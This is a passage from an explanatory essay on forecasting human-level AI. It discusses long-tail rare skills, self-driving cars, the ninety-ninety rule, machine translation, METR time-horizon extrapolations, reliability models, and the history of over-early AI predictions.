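The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 models did worse on it than on a standard test of ordinary objects, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ordinary objects came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues read this as a sign that larger models were closing the gap.

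Language models are similarly weak on rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, adds that they often answer questions on obscure topics with fluent falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty, which makes the gaps hard for users to notice. But models can still learn some rare facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), a fairly small model given five examples in the prompt named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data.

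Forgetting obscure facts also seems to do little harm to reasoning. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that the gap between common and rare knowledge persists in larger models, but also that the latest models contribute directly to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution to an open problem does not appear in the training data, so a system that could use only what it had met often enough would never find one.

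### How shared structure shortens the tail

Hardly anyone has practised dealing with receipts ruined by a flood, but an accountant can ask the bank for its records, look up what evidence the tax office accepts, and estimate the rest, using skills learned for other reasons. If most rare situations are like this, AI has far less to learn than a list of a million of them suggests. As few as 183 basic skills, taken three at a time, give just over a million combinations. A learner with all 183 and a reliable way of combining them could handle the whole list, including combinations it had never seen.

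Neural networks do not automatically combine what they have learned. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits shown as pictures, with 9 the rarest digit. They then tested them on sums containing a 9, most of which were combinations absent from training. Networks that read each picture separately before adding did well, while a network that took in all three at once did much worse. A further test added characters that each appeared exactly once. Networks that memorised these characters and could also combine them got pairs of them right. So memorising rare things, as Feldman recommends, is more useful than it looks, because each one can then be used in many combinations.

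Language models also build some skills out of others. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 small tasks at many points during training. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a composite task was to do that and capitalize every letter. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their parts, and different models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). These results contradict the quantization model's assumption that skills are independent, which Michaud and colleagues had themselves suspected was too simple.

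Dependence between skills can help or hinder learning. One missing skill can prevent a model from learning many composite skills that require it, and when the model learns that skill, the composites can all become learnable at once. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions earlier work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, composites that involved spelling a word backwards remained mostly unlearned throughout the training they examined, though the models were small by current standards.

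Some rare cases can't be built from common parts. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) contrasts colours with ideas about time. Black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, so a model that has learned "black" can apply it to an animal it has rarely seen in that colour. But an idea about time such as "before" is harder to learn this way, because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam" and people seldom mention such things in captions. Arbitrary facts, such as the name of a wormsnake, can't be worked out by reasoning either, but a person would look them up, and AI with a search engine can do the same.

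Researchers should be able to measure how much generalisation shortens the tail. They could choose situations absent from a model's training data, count how many examples it needs to match a competent person, and repeat the count with each new model. If newer models need fewer examples, the tail is getting shorter, and if they need none, it has gone. Plotting accuracy against how often each situation occurs in the training data would give a similar measure, because perfect generalisation would produce a flat line. The rare-concept test by Udandarao and colleagues comes close to this for pictures. Office work is harder to test, because outsiders don't know what data the leading companies used to train their models.

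Human-level AI has to cover the skills of all the professions, though no single person does. An accountant, for example, cannot read an X-ray. The AI must therefore either have all million skills already or learn each one quickly when a job requires it, as a new employee does. Learning skills as they are needed depends on sample efficiency.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is a useful example of how a long tail of rare situations can make forecasts wrong, because engineers have worked on it for decades and companies now record crashes. Early demonstrations were very good. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In 2007 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race on a disused air base in California, where driverless cars had to follow traffic rules among other vehicles for about 60 miles. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, which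 had no pedestrians or cyclists.

Google began its own self-driving project in 2009, which later became Waymo. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of the Google project's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. In October 2025, he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close.

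Many people in the industry expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner than they did. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

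Self-driving cars often failed in situations no engineer would have thought to list. In August 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise drove into wet concrete at roadworks in San Francisco and got stuck. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across the same city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests came in at once that the replies were slow. People avoid driving into wet concrete without being taught to in driving lessons, because they know what it is. The early systems lacked that kind of general knowledge.

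### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the long work that follows a good demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. In his experience, each nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that his team at Tesla achieved two or three in five years.

If one unit of work cuts failures to a tenth, the failure rate after w units is 10<sup>−w</sup>. A demonstration that works 90% of the time takes one unit, and a product that needs five nines (99.999%) takes five. If the demonstration took three years, the product will take another 12 on Karpathy's rule, rather than the four months you would expect if 90% working meant 90% finished.

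His rule gives a reasonable date for self-driving cars. Suppose, for illustration, that a good car in 2014 made one serious mistake every ten miles. Human drivers, in a study of four American cities described below, had about one crash worth reporting to the police every 246,000 miles. Reaching that level would mean cutting the failure rate by a factor of 24,600, or about 4.4 nines. At two to three nines every five years, this would take 7 to 11 years, which puts human-level safety between 2021 and 2025. If the car had made one mistake every thousand miles, it would have taken only four to six years, so the date seems reasonable partly because of the assumed starting point.

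The rule that each nine takes the same effort is optimistic compared with a tail of unrelated skills. Even in the steepest row of the table, where the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k<sup>2</sup>, cutting the uncovered share of occasions to a tenth takes about ten times as many skills. If each nine still took Tesla's engineers the same effort, they must have been dealing with rare situations about ten times as fast at each stage as at the one before. A larger fleet, which meets more of these situations every day, would explain part of that increase, and improvements that fix many situations at once would explain the rest.

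Whether other kinds of AI must become as reliable as self-driving cars depends on the job. Nobody can check a steering decision before the car acts on it, but a lawyer can read an AI's draft contract before the client signs, so an AI whose drafts are right 95% of the time is already useful. Karpathy argues that serious software is closer to driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Long tasks also require greater reliability at each step, because errors compound.

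Patel also objected that much of the delay with self-driving cars came from developing basic perception and enough common sense to understand, for example, a person waving traffic down the road. He argued that today's models already have a good deal of both, so using them in a new occupation might be like bringing a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He thought language models still had many gaps and that nobody knew how much perception and common sense they provided without extra work. He did accept that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical.

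### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo took 11 years to get from the start of the project to its first public driverless service. Its expansion since then provides some evidence on how hard a new city is. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and one of the newest was Denver, which has snowy winters. In Dallas it admitted its first passengers from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone in August (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). An expansion in October took place within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

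One would expect this if most of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco also applies in Dallas. Money helped too, and the dates don't include the months of mapping and testing before a service opens. Even so, the pattern seems to fit Patel's view much better than the view that each new city brings its own long tail of unrelated situations.

Waymo's service is now large. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Bloomberg estimates reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars across the country, a third of them around San Francisco. Karpathy may still be right to doubt whether the business is profitable, since the cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

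The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Karpathy's terms, Waymo's cars were half a nine better.

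The sample was fairly small, with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). The advantage also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) lists 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but slightly more in Austin, where the researchers had very little data. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver would be harder to beat.

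Waymo's own figures cover many more miles and agree well with the study. Over 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, compared with the institute's 81%. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but these are rare enough that the estimate is less certain.

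Comparable numbers for other companies are hard to find. The institute had no mileage data for Cruise, Amazon's Zoox or anyone else, so it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise, which once looked like Waymo's closest competitor, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo's record shows that engineers can handle the long tail of rare situations, but it would be a misleading measure of how companies usually fare.

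Crash rates also reveal little about how much help the cars get. Waymo's remote workers give guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do, but the software keeps driving. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that people were more involved than passengers realise, though he said he was guessing and knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. If remote workers resolve most of the strange situations, the cars can be very safe without being able to handle those situations on their own. A company may be content with that arrangement for years, because a few people can support a large fleet.

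Driverless taxis arrived about a decade later than the 2007 race or the perfect ride of 2014 suggested, but they did arrive, despite failures like the one with the wet concrete. They are safer than the average driver where they operate, and they have spread to new cities much faster than they reached the first one. For human-level AI, this case supports adding years to forecasts based on impressive demonstrations, at least for work in which mistakes are dangerous and nobody can catch them in time, but it gives no reason to think that progress will stop just short of the goal.

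A working service can also arrive well before AI can do everything a person can. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, while someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car and drive in rural Portugal. Karpathy would call self-driving finished when people no longer need a driver's licence. By that standard, it is not finished in December 2026, 40 years after the truck at Carnegie Mellon.

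## The last ten percent of a project

Forty years is unusually long, but programmers expect the end of almost any project to be slow. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs came up with the rule that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. The times deliberately add up to 180%. Jon Bentley printed it as the "Rule of Credibility" in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column from September 1985, and programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule. *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, also gives a gloomier law, usually credited to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time left until a project is finished tends to stay constant.

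If the rule holds for AI, a forecaster could be right that AI already does 90% of what people do and still predict human-level AI much too early, because the last 10% would take as long as everything before it.

### Why the end is slow

A program's main purpose often accounts for little of its code. In Bentley's column, Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University puts the share at less than 10%, with the rest going to chores such as checking data and moving it in and out. A demonstration can skip most of these chores. *The 70% Problem*, an essay on AI coding tools, lists the work that remains after a tool has produced a working draft in seconds. The programmer still has to handle a missing value where a function expects an empty list, fix faults that appear only when many people use the program at once, close any security holes, and make the new code work with the rest of the system. The essay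 estimates that this last 30% takes longer than the first 70%, though that is an experienced programmer's impression and not a measurement.

Other problems appear only when people use the system. "Each new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs," said Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs. Bentley tells of Vic Vyssotsky, who spent a week in the early 1960s speeding up one routine in a compiler, a program that translates code for the computer to run. Vyssotsky introduced a bug that nobody noticed for two years, because the compiler never called that routine in more than 100,000 runs. Users also discover what they want only when they have something to try, so the list of requirements grows late in the project.

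Late repairs take more work too. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research estimated that fixing a bug takes three times the effort once testers have the whole system, and ten times that once customers have it. Bentley, who included the estimate in his column, advised readers to take all the sayings there with a grain of salt.

Progress reports can stay at 90% even if everyone is honest. Suppose a programmer has finished 90 of 100 known tasks. The next week she finishes nine more and discovers ten that nobody had thought of. She has now done 99 of 110 tasks, which is still 90%, and has 11 left instead of 10. Her percentage leaves out any tasks she hasn't discovered yet.

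### How late projects usually are

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people predict how long a task will take by imagining how it will go and neglect how long similar tasks took. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55. Even assuming everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

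In a later experiment in the same paper, students who had to connect their past experience with their current task lost most of their optimism. Remembering past delays alone was not enough, since people easily explain away each one as bad luck.

For large projects, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier collected data on 1,471 information technology projects for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project cost 27% more than planned. But one in six went badly wrong, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. These figures imply that the other five sixths came in about 8% under budget on average:

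(27% − 200% ÷ 6) ÷ (5 ÷ 6) ≈ −8%.

A minority of the projects were disasters, and they accounted for the whole average overrun. A manager who had seen only a few ordinary projects would have little idea of the risk.

None of these factors is large enough to turn years into decades. The students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier's worst projects took about 1.7 times as long as planned. Multiplying a five-year forecast for human-level AI by 1.7 gives eight and a half years. To get a much later date, one has to think human-level AI is less like a software project and more like an unsolved research problem.

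### Machine translation

Computer translation was one of the first such problems in AI. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

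The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on the problem full-time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1960 survey of the field, he argued that early progress had misled his colleagues. They had solved many problems quickly and assumed the few that remained were similar, but they had solved the simplest first, and the rest were "very hard indeed". People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy.

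Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for a small child, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to know this too, since most languages have different words for the two kinds of pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need a kind of universal encyclopedia, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as "utterly chimerical".

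He was right about Dostert's forecast. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government cut most of its funding for the field. Google launched a free translation service in 2006, and its quality improved greatly when the company switched to neural networks in 2016. Dostert had forecast five years, but it took 62, counting to 2016.

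But Bar-Hillel was wrong that the remaining problems were impossible. Language models translate his sentence correctly because they have learned something close to the encyclopedia he thought nobody could build. Machines handle most everyday translation, but people still check translations of contracts and drug labels, so perhaps a last few percent of the problem remains.

The delay is also poor evidence for a general rule about last steps. Researchers had little money for much of those six decades, and they eventually abandoned the 1954 system's hand-written rules and started over with methods that learn from examples. Human-level AI could take very long if developers have to make a similar change, but if current methods are good enough, Dostert's mistake is a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take.

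### Newman's two projects

Newman thinks large software projects require skills that small ones do not. His *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025) compares two projects he helped lead. The first was Writely, which Google later bought and turned into Google Docs. In 2005, three people built an early version in about four months, or one person-year of work. Parts of it were difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it, but each of the three could understand the whole system. They dealt with problems as they came up and did not worry much about the long-term effects of their decisions.

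The second was Scalyr, a company whose software searched huge quantities of computer records to find out why a website was failing. A team that grew to dozens of engineers worked on it for ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Newman says he could not have done this work in 2005. With thousands of servers to run, the engineers could not fix problems one by one, so he had to look at a month of failures and find a single change that would prevent a whole class of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months working out a new strategy and several years rebuilding the system to suit it. He also had to find the cause of delays lasting a fraction of a second. Recording everything would have produced more data than anyone could handle, so he had to record just enough at the right points.

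Newman was arguing against forecasters who think that an AI able to manage a month-long project could manage one of any size just by continuing to plan, notice mistakes and break the work into parts. He replies that the habits that served him well on Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr. He also thinks that the parts of a project are not really separate. An engineer who finishes one part learns small lessons about the rest, and twenty such lessons may lead her to rethink the whole design. An AI agent that does the same part and then loses its memory loses those lessons.

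Two projects by one person are not much evidence. Newman was also six years older when he started Scalyr and had years of experience at Google, so it is hard to tell how much of what he learned came from the size of the projects. But most people who have moved from doing a job to running a department would recognise what he describes.

### Counting the doublings

Newman uses METR's time horizons to turn his argument into a date. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model try the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than the person who takes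 two hours.

When Newman wrote, the best models had a horizon of about two hours, and METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. He argues that software engineering will not be fully automatic until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log<sub>2</sub>(200,000 ÷ 2) ≈ 16.6.

At seven months each, this takes nearly ten years, until about 2035. At four months each, the rate that recent models suggested, it takes until about 2031. Newman would add a few years for getting from 50% success to full competence. He stresses that these estimates all depend on one graph from one study.

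METR has since measured longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she expected more than 100 hours. METR (2026) estimates the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The table extrapolates from Opus 4.6 at both rates.

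| Size of project | Doublings needed from 12 hours | Date at 131 days each | Date at 197 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2.7 | early 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 1 person-year | 7.4 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |
| 100 person-years | 14.0 | early 2031 | summer 2033 |

On the slow trend, a few months of fast progress brought Newman's date forward by about two years. But the date depends much more on the size of the project AI has to manage than on which doubling time is right. The dates in the bottom row are four to six years later than those in the top row.

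Cotra, who now works at METR, makes the best case for the top row. Nobody can divide an hour of debugging among five people, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work is much easier to divide, and managers always break up projects that take years. She suspects that many of these are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size. Some of them could act as managers, and they could keep far more thorough records than people would tolerate.

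She doubts this will fully work, for much the same reason as Newman. People on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that is never written down, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months. Even so, that would be a two-month task rather than a 100-person-year one. She also mentions agents that have written a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually exact specifications, so the agents had little need to work out what anyone wanted.

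A reader of Newman's essay made another good objection, that AI research could be easier to automate than software engineering because, in the reader's experience, research projects on language models usually take three or four months and rarely more than nine. A project for two or three people over several months is about one person-year, the middle row of the table. The objection matters for forecasts because an AI that could do AI research might help build whatever was still missing.

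### How far to trust the trend

The starting point is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks METR had. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a newer model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

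Such errors affect the dates less than one might expect. The whole range from 5.3 to 66 hours is only 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months at the faster rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

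Equal doublings may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast progress of 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come from crossing an easy stretch. That can't explain the later progress, when the best horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. But nobody has data on whether there is a hard stretch between a month and a century of work, where Newman expects one.

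METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. In one comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same jobs. A model that matches 12 hours of a newcomer's work may therefore be matching an hour or two of work by someone who knows the program well. This gap probably shrinks on longer projects, because newcomers have time to learn.

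*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's use inside their own companies. At 80% success, horizons based on the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the trend figures were converted from a general score of AI ability, not measured directly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the dates in the table by nearly two years at the faster rate. The delay would be longer if the gap kept growing. Naam says it grew between June and October, when OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the trend predicted.

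METR has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

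### From half right to reliable

A program that works half the time is rarely any use, so the last part of the job includes making it reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much harder that is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

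(1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>,

and the longest task the agent can do with success rate p is

h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/p).

If an agent completes tasks of length h half the time, it would complete tasks of about h/7 90% of the time and tasks of about h/70 99% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore reach 90% only on tasks of under two hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length nearly four years after the 50% horizon if horizons double every seven months, or a little over two years after if they double every 131 days.

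Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. This would be true of an agent that can't recover from its mistakes, but people seem to do better. On METR's tasks, they succeeded about half the time when the task took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

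Judged by eye, the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts it at between a quarter and a sixth.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate change during a task by raising t/h to a power k:

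(1/2)<sup>(t/h)<sup>k</sup></sup>.

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Using a lower k makes a large difference at high success rates. The table applies both versions to an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
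|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The bottom right figure is hard to take literally. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs 99% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

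Even the falling failure rate may only be a result of averaging over different tasks. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but high for some tasks and low for others. As tasks get longer, success on the high-risk ones soon drops to almost zero, and the remaining successes come from the low-risk ones, where success falls slowly. The average success curve then flattens as if agents became less likely to fail the longer they worked, though the failure rate doesn't fall within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mixture can produce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is in METR's results.

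METR's description of its results suggests that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed probably required something GPT-5 lacked, which fits the argument about missing skills better than the idea that an agent makes mistakes at random.

Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a series of short ones. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did a chain of simple sums in which each step used the previous answer. When the task was 24 steps long, it got them all right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. A second model showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So making a task longer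 can make its early steps harder, as Newman would expect.

But when Zhao gave the first model the correct answer to step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks. This small-scale version of Cotra's approach worked because Zhao supplied a correct answer at the halfway point, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a company's half-finished software design. Zhao tested small models on arithmetic, and the leading models may behave differently.

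### What happens at work

If the last part of a job takes most of the time, AI that speeds up the first part should increase the number of drafts far more than the number of finished products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found something like this among programmers, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

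One can work out roughly what this implies. Suppose coding takes a share c of the work in a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases rise by 30% if

(1 − c) + c ÷ 2.8 = 1 ÷ 1.3,

which makes c about 36%. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would then rise by only about 56%. The calculation is crude, because 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been code that nobody needed. It still shows how the slow parts of a job come to limit the whole once the fast parts speed up.

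In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), Hao He and colleagues found better results among 802 programmers at a single firm, which had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per programmer did double, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise, so the extra work was not full of obvious faults. However, the programmers could have doubled their number of changes partly by making each one smaller. A poor design may also cause trouble years later without anyone undoing the change that introduced it.

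Radiology shows the same problem outside programming. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015.

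Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. Mousa cites an estimate that reading images takes 36% of a radiologist's time. The rest includes talking to patients and other doctors, which is why Newman also uses radiology as an example of a job that involves more than its most visible task. Even for reading images, many programs look for only one condition, and they can do much worse in a hospital whose scanners differ from those that produced their training data.

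However, employment is a poor measure of what AI can do. Regulators and insurers often require a doctor to sign the report, whether or not the doctor improves it. Faster reading can also lead hospitals to order more scans. Radiologists might therefore keep their jobs for years after AI could do all their work, so an employment forecast could fail even if a forecast of AI's abilities was right. Hinton's prediction was early about both, but the number of radiologists alone could not have shown that it was early about AI's abilities.

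### What percentage is done

The ninety-ninety rule is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what percentage of human-level AI is done. A programmer who reports 90% can at least compare the finished work with a list of tasks. With METR's measure, the percentage depends on whether one counts hours or doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 0.006% of the 200,000 hours in a Scalyr-sized project. But progress has come in doublings, and GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. Going from two seconds to 12 hours took 14.4 doublings, and reaching 200,000 hours takes 28.4, so on that scale AI is about halfway. If Cotra's 80 hours are enough, it is 84% of the way.

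The planning fallacy also applies to some forecasts more than others. It describes people who imagine each step of a plan and add up the times. Someone who extends METR's trend looks instead at how long earlier progress took, which Buehler and his colleagues found to help. That forecast's weakness is that its record of progress comes mostly from tasks a computer can mark. Those tasks leave out much of the slow work at the end of a project, such as fitting new code into an old system or finding out that the customer wanted something else.

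A project doesn't have to be slow at the end, either. Most of Flyvbjerg and Budzier's projects ended close to budget, and robotaxis spread much faster once the first cities were working. The rule also assumes that the same people finish the work at the same pace, but AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied this at Anthropic in November and observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

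## Whether forecasts of AI have in fact been too early

Researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when human-level AI will arrive, but it is hard to check whether they tend to expect it too early, because it hasn't arrived yet. Until it does, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those that were too early.

### The early optimists

The best-known failed forecasts come from the founders of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In a 1960 essay, which he reprinted in a 1965 book, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

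In another study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) read such predictions in their original context and concluded that people often exaggerate them. Simon, for example, also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. This defends him only partly, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is smaller there than in other jobs. But Simon did see, 28 years before Moravec's book, that machines would have trouble in rough physical surroundings.

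The boldest quotation of the period may be invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the journalist of making up quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. If these are roughly the same event, he moved his date back 16 years in eight years, as one would expect if he was finding new difficulties faster than anyone was solving the old ones.

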